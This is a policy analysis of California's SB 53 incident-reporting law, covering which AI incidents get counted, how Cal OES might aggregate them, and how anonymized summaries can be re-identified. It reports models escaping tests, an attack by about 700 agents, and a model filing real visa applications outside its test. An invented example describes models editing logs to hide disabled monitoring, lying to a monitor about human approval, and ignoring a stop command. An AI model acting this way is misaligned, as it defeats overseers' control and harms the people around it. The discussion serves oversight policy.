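A broader duty might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic searched its logs voluntarily, and a company that expected each discovery to bring legal trouble might search less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena, who favor broader reporting, acknowledge that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it must report only what they uncover and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

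Supporters of a narrow law can also cite the Legislature's findings, which call for "targeted interventions" and for sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that respond too early may lock in ineffective policies, though they also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader bill might also have failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the authors had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, and Senator Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to write a bill the governor would sign.

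The main argument against the threshold is that it captures events the state would hear about anyway. An AI-assisted attack that killed more than 50 people would be on the news within hours. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting is most useful for events that would otherwise stay inside a company, such as the theft of a model or a safeguard failure that happened to hurt nobody.

They also find the deception rule circular. A company must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the incident shows a greater catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report, but often nobody can answer those questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. The Hugging Face case supports this, since the best evidence of deception emerged more than a month after the break-in.

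When companies have no duty to report an incident, the state depends on them to disclose it voluntarily. According to Xinhua, the Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of its more than 80 incidents public. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not show that they had no similar incidents. Voluntary disclosure can also penalize openness, because companies that reveal their failures attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

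The required report is so short that the worry about burdening companies is not very persuasive. The worry about the volume of reports is more serious, but lawmakers could reduce it. Among events that cause no harm, they could require reports of only the most serious, such as break-ins at outside companies, and exclude ordinary cheating on tests. Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. OpenAI has since asked for a broader law, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting.

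### Which incidents Cal OES reviews

Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public, and under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the annual summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. An incident reported by a member of the public could therefore go uncounted because nobody at Cal OES reviewed it.

Cal OES's review of reports from people other than the developer matters most when the developer has not reported the incident. An employee of a hacked company or an outside researcher might report an incident that the developer missed or decided was not reportable. Cal OES has good reasons not to promise a full review of every such report, since some will be mistaken or impossible to check. But if it rarely reviews them, the summary will mostly reflect developers' own judgments about which incidents qualify.

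The law does not explain what a review involves. Cal OES might read a report and file it, or it might question the company and decide for itself whether the event met the definition. The incident-reporting section gives it no express power to demand documents or interview staff. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because officials may not know what information they need until after a serious event.

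Cal OES will also have to decide how to handle reports that fall short of the definition. Suppose a cautious developer reports a break-in that hurt nobody, and Cal OES concludes that it was not a critical safety incident. Strictly, it does not belong in the summary, which covers only "critical safety incidents". Cal OES could still mention such reports separately, which would give readers more information than leaving them out.

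SB 53 encourages voluntary reports about smaller models, but all four parts of its definition of a critical safety incident depend on a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, the definition excludes any incident involving only a smaller model, so the encouragement has no effect. Cal OES could avoid that result by applying the same tests to smaller models, but it would then need to decide whether to include these cases in the total.

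Incidents might also enter the summary without a formal report. The review duty refers to incident "reports," while the summary clause refers to "incidents" that Cal OES has reviewed. Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their break-ins and sharing information. If Cal OES learned of an event through such contacts and the event did meet the definition, it could arguably review and count it even if nobody had used the portal.

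### Incidents reported under a federal rule

Some incidents that meet the definition could go unreported to California, because SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's. Cal OES must designate the standard by regulation, and the standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that declares it will follow a federal standard designated by Cal OES complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard. Failing to meet the standard counts as a violation of SB 53. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the standard no longer qualifies.

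Letting companies report to a federal agency instead of Cal OES would spare them from reporting the same event twice, and a federal agency might be better placed to handle incidents that affect national security. But only about five companies are likely to report, so if even one switched to a federal system, the annual summary could lose a substantial share of its incidents. Cal OES could review those incidents only if the company or the federal agency chose to share its reports.

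It is unclear whether Cal OES has designated any federal standard, but there seems to have been little for it to designate. Snow testified in August that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk, and Mission Local noted in September that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. A designation is still possible, because a federal guidance document would be enough. If Cal OES does designate a standard, it could avoid misleading readers by stating in the summary how many developers report elsewhere.

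### How many reports Cal OES has received

No official count of incident reports appears to be public. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in through the portal. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, then said that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He did not give a number or say whether it was zero.

Other official sources do not supply a count. The Cal OES page for the portal describes the reporting system but gives no total. The state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing date for the first annual summary. The governor's November announcement mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, but the phrase refers to events in the industry, not reports to Cal OES.

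Cal OES could probably release a total without waiting for the summary. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, but a total would reveal little about any of them.

The first count could plausibly be zero or close to it. Most reportable events involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the widely reported break-ins of 2026 involved none of these. The state has already said that the most prominent break-in did not qualify. If OpenAI's 80-plus losses of control were similarly harmless, the summary could omit all of them except any that met the strict conditions for deception. Developers also make the first decision about whether to report, and the definition gives them plenty of room not to.

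The count could still be higher. Snow said the state's cybersecurity center had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations after the break-ins and scheduled more meetings, which might lead some to report borderline cases. A developer could also have reported that a model deceived it during internal use. Because incident reports are confidential, the public might first learn of such a case from the annual summary.

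## What aggregated information can look like

After determining which incidents to count, Cal OES has to decide how to present them. SB 53 requires it both to anonymize the information by removing identities and to aggregate it by combining cases.

If Cal OES named a company and said it had reported three incidents, the figure would be aggregated but not anonymous. A paragraph about one incident at "a frontier developer" would be anonymous but not aggregated. A summary that is both could be anything from a single number to a detailed table, and the Legislature would learn much more from some versions than others.

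### Six invented incidents in four formats

In this invented example, the law covers five developers, A to E. Over one year, A, B and C report six incidents in total, and D and E report none. Cal OES reviews all six.

| Developer | Kind of incident | Internal use? | Injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deception of the developer | Yes | No |
| A | Deception of the developer | Yes | No |
| A | Deception of the developer | No | No |
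| B | Deception of the developer | No | No |
| B | Loss of control | No | Yes |
| C | Theft of model weights | No | Yes |

#### A single total

Cal OES could write only that it had reviewed six critical safety incidents. A legislator would learn that companies were using the reporting system, but nothing about the incidents' causes or remedies, whether they had led to dozens of deaths or none, or whether half of them came from one company.

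#### Totals by category

Cal OES could instead list four cases of deception, one loss of control, one theft of weights and no catastrophes. A loss of control or a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a legislator who knew the definitions could work out that at least two incidents had hurt or killed someone, but not how many people were harmed or how badly.

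The summary would still omit the causes. A foreign intelligence service might have stolen the weights, or an employee might have taken them, and a legislator would want different remedies for each.

#### Categories crossed with internal use

Splitting each category by internal use gives eight cells, four of which are empty in this example.

| Kind of incident | Internal use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
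| Deception of the developer | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 |
| Theft of model weights | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |

The legislator now knows that half of the deception cases happened during internal use and that both injuries happened elsewhere. That could affect policy, since a rule that applied only when a company released a model might do nothing about the two internal cases. Cal OES should be able to fill in this table from the incident reports.

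The table still omits causes and remedies, and its smaller numbers make it easier to guess which company is behind an incident. It also doesn't show whether the two internal cases came from one company or two. Cal OES could add that three developers had reported incidents, and that figure would be anonymous and aggregated.

#### Short descriptions without names

Cal OES could also describe each incident in a sentence or two:

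- During internal use, a model deleted entries from its activity log to hide that it had turned off a monitoring tool. The developer moved its logs to a system that models cannot edit.
- During internal use, a model added false entries to its activity log to hide a forbidden network connection. The developer made the same change.
- A released model told the developer's monitoring system that a person had approved a blocked task. The developer now checks approvals separately.
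- A released model rewrote its activity log to hide that it had copied a password. The developer is still investigating.
- A model running warehouse equipment ignored a command to stop, and a worker broke an arm. The developer added a physical off switch.
- An intruder used a contractor's password to steal a model's weights, then used the model to shut down a clinic's computers. A patient was injured when treatment stopped. The developer now restricts contractors' access.

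These descriptions are far more useful than the totals. In three of the four deception cases, a model had changed its own activity log. D and E could check whether their models can do the same, and a legislator could ask why companies allowed models to edit their own logs.

Descriptions also have drawbacks. They are easier to trace to a company, and on a strict reading of the law they are not aggregated. Cal OES might not know the causes and remedies. A vivid case can distract readers. A legislator might remember the broken arm and forget the altered logs, even if the logs were the better warning of a future disaster.

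Cal OES could avoid some of these problems by aggregating the causes. It could write that models had altered their own activity logs in three of the six incidents, and that developers had fixed the weakness in two of them. This would satisfy even a strict reading of the law, and other developers could act on it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes two goals of incident reporting: learning from failures and holding companies accountable. The paper notes that systems rarely serve both, because the goals often call for opposite designs. An anonymous summary can do little to hold a particular company accountable, so it is probably most useful for learning, which favors the formats that include the causes of incidents.

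### How a federal program reports laboratory incidents

The Federal Select Agent Program has published annual reports on a comparable problem for about a decade. The program regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a branch of the Department of Agriculture run it.

Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of these materials. A loss means that a laboratory cannot account for some material. A release includes exposing a worker, even if nothing leaves the building.

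#### What the public report contains

The program had 230 registered organizations at the end of 2024. That year it received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft.

The report gives enough detail to put the number of releases in context. Only 83 of the 273 reports came from registered organizations. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, which include clinical laboratories that find a dangerous pathogen in a sample sent for diagnosis. The program agreed with the laboratories that 42 releases posed little or no risk of exposing workers. In 224 of the remaining 231, the laboratories provided medical services, such as checkups or preventive antibiotics, to a total of 945 people, and nobody became ill.

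The nine losses were even less serious than they sounded. In a one-page summary of the same report, the Federal Select Agent Program explained that a laboratory had recovered the material in one case and that the other eight were record-keeping problems. A table listing only "nine losses" would have misled readers.

The annual report does not name the laboratories involved in these incidents. It lists typical causes of releases, such as spills, needlesticks and animal bites, but does not give the number of releases from each cause.

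#### What Congress receives

The program's separate report to Congress on 2020 does give counts by cause. The advocacy group Judicial Watch obtained this document, USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), through a public records request. It covers 13 losses and 158 releases. Staff had destroyed samples by mistake in nine of the losses and made accounting errors in the other four.

In the table of releases, 84 of the 89 releases at unregistered organizations involved handling a pathogen outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Registered organizations had a wider mix of problems, including 19 equipment failures, 16 spills and 13 failures of protective gear. From these causes, an official could reasonably conclude that unregistered organizations needed better handling of unfamiliar samples and registered ones needed better maintenance, among other things.

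Some counts in the table are very small, including one animal bite or scratch, one decontamination failure and one escaped animal. The report also describes, without naming anyone, one case in which a worker at an unregistered organization caught an infection from animals, was treated and recovered. The organization found no sign that the infection had spread.

USDA and HHS combined totals with a short case description, and Cal OES could do the same if it reads "aggregated" loosely. But the federal example doesn't settle what California's law means, because the reporting provision in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* does not contain the words "anonymized and aggregated."

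The federal provision sets three content requirements that SB 53 does not. The annual report to Congress must summarize the number and nature of the notifications, describe what the government did about them and identify gaps in safety practices.

#### What the government withholds

The U.S. Code bars the agencies involved from disclosing laboratories' notifications of thefts, losses and releases in response to public records requests. The agencies also cannot disclose registration documents that would reveal a registered laboratory's identity or location. California's exemption for incident reports has a similar effect.

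Congress has better access to incident information than California's Legislature, where the annual summary may be all that most members see. The federal confidentiality rules do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. If an incident happens at a federal laboratory, the health secretary must tell two congressional committees within 72 hours which laboratory it was and what happened, and must follow up within another 14 days.

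#### How far California can copy it

The federal program has more than 200 registered organizations, so it can publish an entry of "1" with much less risk of exposing anyone than Cal OES can with about five developers. Readers can also see from its register how many organizations could have reported. Cal OES has no public list of frontier developers, but it could still state how many it believes the law covers.

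The federal program's reports for 2020 to 2024 each came out between September and November of the following year, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. Cal OES will have far fewer incidents to process, but it may also need several months if it includes causes and outcomes.

### What counts as one incident?

SB 53 does not define where one incident ends and the next begins. An occasional odd choice about how to separate incidents could double the total if there were only six reports, though it would barely affect a total based on thousands.

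The text that Counsel Stack reproduces requires a developer to report any incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models," so a single incident can involve several models. The reporting form must also include "the date" of the incident, which suggests that an incident is a distinct event, though it could presumably last more than a day.

#### One attack by 700 agents

The number of incidents reported can depend heavily on the unit counted. The Hugging Face break-in, which Cal OES did not consider reportable, would be about 700 incidents if counted by the agents that took part, and one if counted by attacks or victims.

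Counting the attack as one incident is more sensible, because the agents attacked the same company during the same test and coordinated with each other. The number of agents also depends on how a developer divides up the work. A single agent carrying out the whole attack could have done the same damage, and it would be odd for the total to fall from 700 to one in that case.

Cal OES could still publish the number of agents as a measure of scale. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents raises different safety questions from an attack by one.

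#### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case from 2026 that is harder to classify. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Nothing in this account suggests that the case was reportable under SB 53.

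Cal OES could count 20 incidents, one for each application. It could instead count the underlying failure once, since the same model made the same mistake each time, or twice, if it treats May and August separately.

Counting the failure once is probably best, because 20 applications with one cause need one fix. But a single entry would leave out that the model kept making the mistake months later, which might be the most worrying part. A summary could show both the shared cause and the repetition by listing one incident with 20 applications.

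Recent federal guidance, as Hoefer summarizes it, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The plural "actions" suggests that several acts by one agent can form one incident. It is less clear how to count many agents acting together. The guidance also does not govern California's summary.

#### Why the unit affects more than the total

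Counting related events as one incident or several can determine whether they are reportable, because the harm from a catastrophic risk must come from a single incident. Suppose a model helped someone carry out five chemical attacks that killed 12 people each. The 60 deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 only if the attacks counted as one incident.

Developers also have a reason to group events together. Penalties apply per violation, so a large frontier developer would rather have failed to report one incident than 20. A company might also prefer a lower total for the industry. If Cal OES counted filings as they arrived, the total would partly reflect how each company grouped its events.

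Cal OES should therefore apply its own rule for counting incidents and explain it in the summary. A reasonable rule would treat events as a single incident if they had the same cause and happened during the same test or deployment. Some cases would still be debatable, but readers would know how Cal OES reached the total.

#### Incidents that fit two categories

A model might deceive its developer, escape the developer's control, and then injure someone. This single incident would fall into two of the law's categories, so the category totals would add up to more than the number of incidents.

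The federal laboratory program has used two methods to count items that fit more than one category. In the 2020 report to Congress, USDA and HHS counted six releases under two causes each and explained in a footnote why the figures did not add up to the total. In its 2024 figures, the Federal Select Agent Program counted inspections with several purposes only under their main purpose and listed the others in a note.

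The first method suits the annual summary better. If Cal OES had to choose a main category, it might list the case above as a loss of control, and the table would not show the deception.

#### Amended reports

If a developer amends its report, Cal OES should attach the amendment to the original and count the incident once. This is simple if the original and the amendment both arrive in time for the same annual summary.

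An amendment is harder to handle if it arrives after Cal OES has included the incident in a published summary. Under the law, each summary covers incidents reviewed "since the preceding report," so a second review could put the same incident in two summaries. The new information could also change an earlier total. In the invented example, developer C might discover that the stolen weights did not contribute to the patient's injury. The theft would then no longer qualify, and the published total of six should have been five.

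Cal OES could include a short list of corrections to earlier summaries in each new one. Otherwise, a legislator who added up several years of totals would include mistakes the office already knew about.

#### Duplicate reports

Several parties may report the same event. For example, if a developer's model attacked a company, both the developer and an employee of that company might report it. Two developers might also report the same event if one developer's model stole the other's weights.

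Cal OES should combine these reports rather than discard any, because each may contain something new. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife that shows how useful duplicates can be. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the federal database and added information to another 7% of entries, which other sources had also reported.

Matching the reports may take some work because Cal OES might have only a date and a short description. A member of the public might also know when the damage appeared but not when the incident began.

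The summary could give separate counts of reports and incidents, such as "nine reports about six incidents." The two are easy to confuse, even for an experienced agency. In its 2024 figures, the Federal Select Agent Program wrote that the 945 people who received medical services came from 41 registered and 190 unregistered "entities." These add up to 231, the same as the number of releases that exposed workers, so the program had probably counted reports and labeled them as organizations.

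## Whether developers stay anonymous when only a few report

Cal OES can easily remove company names from the annual summary, but it is much harder to keep readers from working out which company an incident involved. With only about five developers to choose from, preventing that may be impossible for some incidents.

Re-identification means working out which company is described in information published without names. It usually relies on details that identify nobody on their own, which *Data De-Identification Guidelines* (Aggarwal, 2025) calls quasi-identifiers. The guidelines, a template for departments in California's health and human services agency, include the example of a medical provider that treated two patients with heart disease. The number alone doesn't identify the patients, because the provider sees thousands of people. If the data also show that both are Black girls under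 ten in a particular region, a reader might recognize them.

For an AI incident, the quasi-identifiers could include the month, the kind of incident, the victim's industry and whether the incident happened during internal use.

### How little a reader needs to know

The answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates provides one bit of information. Identifying one of N equally likely candidates takes log2(N) bits. Identifying one hospital out of 6,000 therefore takes about 12.6 bits. Identifying one developer out of five takes about 2.3 bits, so three well-chosen questions are always enough.

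Even a short entry in the summary could contain up to 6.6 bits of information. The law's four kinds of incident supply up to 2 bits, the internal-use flag up to 1 and the month up to 3.6, which together allow 96 combinations. That is nearly three times the information a reader needs to single out one of five developers, but only about half of what they would need to single out one of 6,000 hospitals.

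These figures are upper limits. If almost every incident involved deception, readers would learn very little from the category. The month helps only if readers can connect it to something else, such as a news story. But even if most of those 6.6 bits didn't help, a reader might still have enough information to identify the developer.

Some readers also start with fewer than five candidates. A developer can rule itself out, which leaves four companies, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If two developers have announced that they reported nothing, and readers believe them, the public has only three candidates left.

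### Learning something about every developer

Readers can sometimes learn something about an unnamed company without linking it to any incident. If the summary listed zero thefts of model weights, for example, readers would know that Cal OES had reviewed no such theft at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer.

Rules for protecting health and education data often treat zeros as safe to publish. CT Open Data's *Data aggregation*, a Connecticut guide, hides small numbers but leaves zeros visible. Showing zeros is probably fine in California's annual summary too, since a count of zero wouldn't embarrass any developer.

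Anonymity can also fail when every developer reports the same kind of incident. If Cal OES wrote that all five developers had reported a model deceiving them, readers would know this unflattering fact about each one. The Oregon Public Health Division's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) advise against publishing rates of 100%. Cal OES could write "several developers" instead, but in a group of five, each would still be a likely candidate.

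### Three attacks on the invented incidents

The six invented incidents from the previous section show how re-identification could work. Developer A reported three cases of deception (two during internal use), B reported one case of deception and the loss of control in a warehouse, C reported the stolen weights, and D and E reported nothing.

#### Matching an incident to a public source

Suppose a local newspaper reported that hackers had shut down a clinic's computers with a model stolen from C. Anyone who read the story would recognize the incident in Cal OES's summary, even if the summary were only a table with a "1" next to theft of model weights.

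Identifying B from the warehouse accident might take two steps. A news story could name the company that made the equipment, and that company's website could name B as its AI supplier.

A's internal incidents are harder to trace because they had no outside victims. But developers publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. If A's next system card mentioned that an early version had edited its own activity logs, a reader could link A to the incident in the summary. A would then have an incentive to leave the episode out of the system card, which would be bad for everyone else.

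The details of an incident can identify the developer even if a summary leaves out its name. KQED reported that the Hugging Face break-in involved stolen credentials and more than 17,000 automated actions, and a summary that included that number would identify OpenAI. Even "a model escaped from its test environment" would have narrowed the field to two companies in July 2026, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures by then. A reader could still have guessed wrong if a third developer had had a similar failure without disclosing it.

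A match often reveals less than it seems to. If the newspaper has already named C, the reader learns only what the article left out, such as that the thief used a contractor's password. Whether that detail does harm depends on what it is.

#### Subtracting one's own reports

Developers know what they filed, so they can learn more from the summary than the public can. If a developer filed three reports, all about deception, and Cal OES publishes a total of six, the developer knows that its rivals filed the other three. If Cal OES also reports that four of the six incidents involved deception, the developer knows that exactly one of those four happened at another company.

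Subtraction reveals the most when only two developers file, because each can subtract its own reports from the total to get the other's count. If A filed three reports and B filed two, the total would be five. A would learn that the other developer had filed two, and B could do the same calculation. Each would have to know that nobody else had filed, which Cal OES would reveal by publishing the number of reporting developers. They would still have to work out who the other developer was.

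Outsiders can do the same if some companies talk about their own incidents, which makes the other companies less anonymous. If A and B both publicized everything they had reported, anyone could subtract their five incidents from the total of six and conclude that one other developer had reported one incident.

#### Recovering a hidden number

Cal OES might try to protect developers by hiding small cells, which are table entries that cover very few cases. For example, it could hide every count of one or two but publish the zeros and the larger totals.

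| Kind of incident | Internal use | Other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | hidden | hidden | 4 |
| Loss of control | 0 | hidden | hidden |
| Theft of model weights | 0 | hidden | hidden |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | hidden | 4 | 6 |

This table looks well protected, but a reader can recover every number in it:

- Six incidents minus four in other use leaves two in internal use.
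- The other internal-use cells are all zero, so both of those incidents were deception.
- Four cases of deception minus two leaves two in other use.
- Four incidents in other use minus those two leaves two, for loss of control and theft together.
- Cal OES would have printed a zero if either cell were empty, so each must be one.

The reader needs no news story or inside knowledge for this, only subtraction.

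### What the usual defenses would leave

Statisticians have several ways to prevent these attacks. Most work well for large populations, but some leave almost no information when applied to six incidents.

#### Official rules and whether they apply

None of the usual official rules appears to bind Cal OES. Aggarwal's guidelines apply to departments of the health and human services agency, and Cal OES is not one of them. The guidelines protect individuals with a legal right to privacy, who could include an injured patient but not an AI company.

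A California regulation, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 97416*, requires people who publish findings from certain state health data to use the methods in the 2016 edition of these guidelines. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Federal guidance on anonymizing data does not cover California's summaries. Aggarwal refers readers to a guide on de-identifying government datasets from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but the guide does not govern a California report about companies. Federal health programs also have numerical limits. Users of Medicare data may not publish counts from 1 to 10, according to Duke University's guide for researchers, *Cell Size Suppression Requirements*, but that limit applies only to the health data.

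Cal OES could still borrow any of these methods voluntarily, and explain in the summary which one it had used.

#### Minimum cell sizes and complementary suppression

A minimum cell size is a rule against publishing counts below a set number. With a minimum of three, all four nonzero counts in the table above would be withheld, since they are two, two, one and one.

Merging categories does not help much. Both CalHHS's *4.4 Statistical Masking*, another part of the California guidance, and the Oregon guidelines suggest combining categories when numbers are small. Cal OES could merge loss of control and theft into "incidents that caused an injury," but the merged category would still contain only two cases.

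The count of four deception cases meets the minimum by itself. But if Cal OES published it next to the total of six, readers could work out that two incidents remained, which is below the minimum. Cal OES would therefore also have to hide either the four or the six. Complementary suppression is the term for hiding a number that would be safe by itself because it reveals another.

Cal OES would probably keep the total. If it published "six incidents, none a catastrophe," readers could divide the six among the other three categories in ten ways, assuming each had at least one. So a minimum of three, properly applied, replaces fairly detailed information about six incidents with one total and perhaps a zero.

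The CT Open Data guide requires hiding a second value only when a row or column has just one hidden value. Under that rule, with a minimum count of three, only loss of control and theft would be hidden, and readers could work out both. The guide's actual rule is to hide counts of five or less, so the total of six would be just large enough to publish. Under the Medicare limit, Cal OES could not publish even the total.

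Cal OES could also require a minimum number of companies instead of incidents, which makes more sense if the aim is to protect them. The four cases of deception came from only two developers, so they would fail a minimum of three, while the total would just pass.

#### Dominance rules

A dominance rule hides a figure if one or two contributors account for too much of it. Company A supplied three of the four deception cases, or 75%, so a rule with a 60% limit for one company would hide the deception count. Companies A and B together supplied five of the six incidents, or 83%, so an 80% limit for two companies would hide the total as well.

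These rules are most useful for amounts, such as financial losses. Suppose the theft at C caused $90 million in losses and the warehouse accident at B caused $1 million. A published total of $91 million would show the public almost exactly what the theft had cost, and B could subtract its own $1 million to get the exact figure.

#### K-anonymity

K-anonymity applies when an agency publishes a separate entry for each case. It requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in the entries to appear in at least *k* of them, so that no entry can be singled out by them.

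If Cal OES listed the kind of incident and the internal-use flag for all six incidents, the loss of control and the theft would each be unique. Merging them into one category for injuries would produce three pairs, which satisfies the rule for *k* = 2. Adding the month would probably make every entry unique again. For *k* = 3, Cal OES would have to remove so much detail that all six entries looked the same, making the summary no more informative than a total.

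The rule also counts entries rather than companies. Both deception cases in internal use happened at A, so having two of them does not make the company harder to identify.

#### Pooling several years

If the same pattern repeated for three years, Cal OES would have 18 incidents: 12 cases of deception, three losses of control and three thefts. Every nonzero cell would then reach the minimum of three, even if the incidents were also split by internal use.

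Pooling would preserve much more information than the other methods, but the Legislature would have to wait longer for details. Cal OES must produce a report every year, so it could publish a total each time and add the pooled categories every third year. Details about incidents from 2026 might then first appear in 2029. Cal OES would also have to avoid publishing yearly categories between those reports, because readers could subtract them from the pooled figures.

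Pooling increases the number of incidents but not the number of companies. If all three losses of control happened at company B, pooling them would not make B harder to identify.

#### Added noise

An agency can also change its figures slightly at random. This works well for a city of a million people, where reporting 4,212 residents in a neighborhood instead of 4,210 makes little difference.

Differential privacy is a formal version of this idea. A common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one participant could change the result and ε is a setting, with smaller values giving more privacy. If ε is 1, hiding whether one incident occurred requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Hiding all three of A's incidents requires about 4.2, enough to turn a total of six into two or ten.

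Adding random noise to the counts is poorly suited to the annual summary. A legislator needs to know whether someone stole a model's weights, and a table that randomly showed zero or two thefts would be worse than one that marked the number as withheld.

### Europe's anonymized incident summaries

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) has faced this problem for years. It publishes annual summaries of security incidents at telecom companies and trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and similar tools. National authorities collect the companies' reports and send summaries to ENISA, which removes country and company names.

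#### One incident in 28 countries

The first trust-service summary covered the second half of 2016. All 28 EU countries took part, but 27 had nothing to report, according to ENISA's *Annual Incident Analysis Report for the Trust Service Providers* (2017). Cal OES could face the same situation if it reviews only one incident.

ENISA described the single incident in some detail. For ten hours after a system update, customers could not check whether electronic signature certificates were valid. The failure happened on a public holiday and potentially affected 41,000 subscribers, about 20% of the total.

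If 41,000 subscribers were 20% of the company's total, it had about 205,000. A reader could look for providers of that size and compare their outages with national holidays. That might not be enough to identify the company, but someone in the industry would have a good chance.

#### Two cases that readers could trace

The next summary is a better test because outside sources can confirm some of the matches. ENISA's *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2017* (2018) covers 13 incidents and says it leaves out details about individual countries or providers. Five of the incidents involved ROCA, a flaw in widely used security chips that could let an attacker calculate a secret key from a public one.

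In an unnamed country, the ROCA vulnerability affected hundreds of thousands of national identity cards issued over three years. The authorities closed a database of public keys and suspended the affected cards. Citizens had to update them remotely or at service points.

That country was almost certainly Estonia. According to an official email quoted in The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017), Estonia had closed its public key database. *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), from the country's information system authority (RIA), describes the suspension of 760,000 certificates and the choice between updating remotely or at a police service point. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) adds that Estonia was able to suspend its certificates while other countries revoked theirs.

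Another unnamed country had a problem only with the electronic signatures on its identity cards. It revoked hundreds of thousands of certificates and issued new ones with longer keys. The country was probably Slovakia. The Slovak public broadcaster STVR reported in *Interior Ministry shuts down e-Signature system* that about 300,000 cardholders were affected and that the ministry planned to issue more secure keys. The government portal slovensko.sk lists a collective revocation of identity-card certificates on October 30, 2017. The match is less certain than Estonia's, because the flaw also affected cards in several other EU countries.

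The press had already covered ROCA widely, but a reader who matches ENISA's descriptions to these incidents also learns how severely each national authority rated its own. Both incidents received the highest rating, "disastrous." Estonia's supervisor gave that rating to an incident whose risk the country's government had publicly called theoretical.

A third ROCA case shows how to prevent this. ENISA wrote only that a provider in one country had to revoke a small number of certificates. That description could fit many providers, so it would be very hard to trace.

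#### More recent summaries

ENISA's later case descriptions contain fewer identifying details. *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 44 incidents across 24 countries, though half of those countries reported none. Five example cases give the service affected, the cause and the equipment involved, but no dates, durations or numbers of customers. One describes a provider that disconnected all its systems after a ransomware attack. A reader might match this case to a news story, but the description alone is not distinctive.

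The statistics still contain very small cells. Only six incidents were malicious, and the report gives their causes as percentages, so a cause listed at 16% must be a single incident. Those six incidents accounted for 92% of the user hours lost (affected users multiplied by the length of each outage). If most of those hours came from one provider, a dominance rule would have hidden the figure.

The telecom summary, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), is larger. It covers 188 incidents from 28 countries, but reports only one near miss and three arson attacks. The arson attacks together caused the loss of 93 million user hours. Fires that disrupt phone service on that scale tend to make the news, so a determined reader could probably identify at least one of them.

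The amounts in an earlier telecom summary posed a similar problem. *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (Lule, 2024) attributed about 10 billion of the 11.2 billion user hours lost that year to messaging apps and similar services. Anyone who remembered a huge messaging outage in 2022 could use the figure to estimate its size roughly.

ENISA's experience suggests that removing names works reasonably well for ordinary incidents but badly for famous ones. ENISA also covers many providers across more than 20 countries, which makes each one harder to identify. Cal OES has only about five developers, and journalists follow all of them closely.

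Anonymity has also made ENISA's figures less useful. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, complained that the published data were too coarse to show whether a shift in the causes of incidents came from a new EU law or from a particular region or industry.

### Does it matter if readers identify a company?

#### Candor and security

The usual argument for anonymity is that people report more honestly when they do not expect public blame. Wei and Heim describe fear of identification as a main reason individuals fail to report incidents. Their best example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. It removes identifying details from reports, generally keeps the reports out of enforcement, and has received more than two million of them since 1975. Similarly, Lule writes that in Europe, leaving out countries and providers makes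 reporting "less sensitive" for telecom companies.

The aviation system takes voluntary reports from individuals, while SB 53 requires companies to report. Wei and Heim also found little research on anonymity in mandatory reporting by companies. Most such systems either publish the company's name or keep it confidential, though the government knows who reported.

Candor still matters under SB 53 because developers have a lot of discretion over what they report. A company that expects bad publicity might interpret the reporting requirement as narrowly as possible each time, and Cal OES would not receive the information most useful to other developers.

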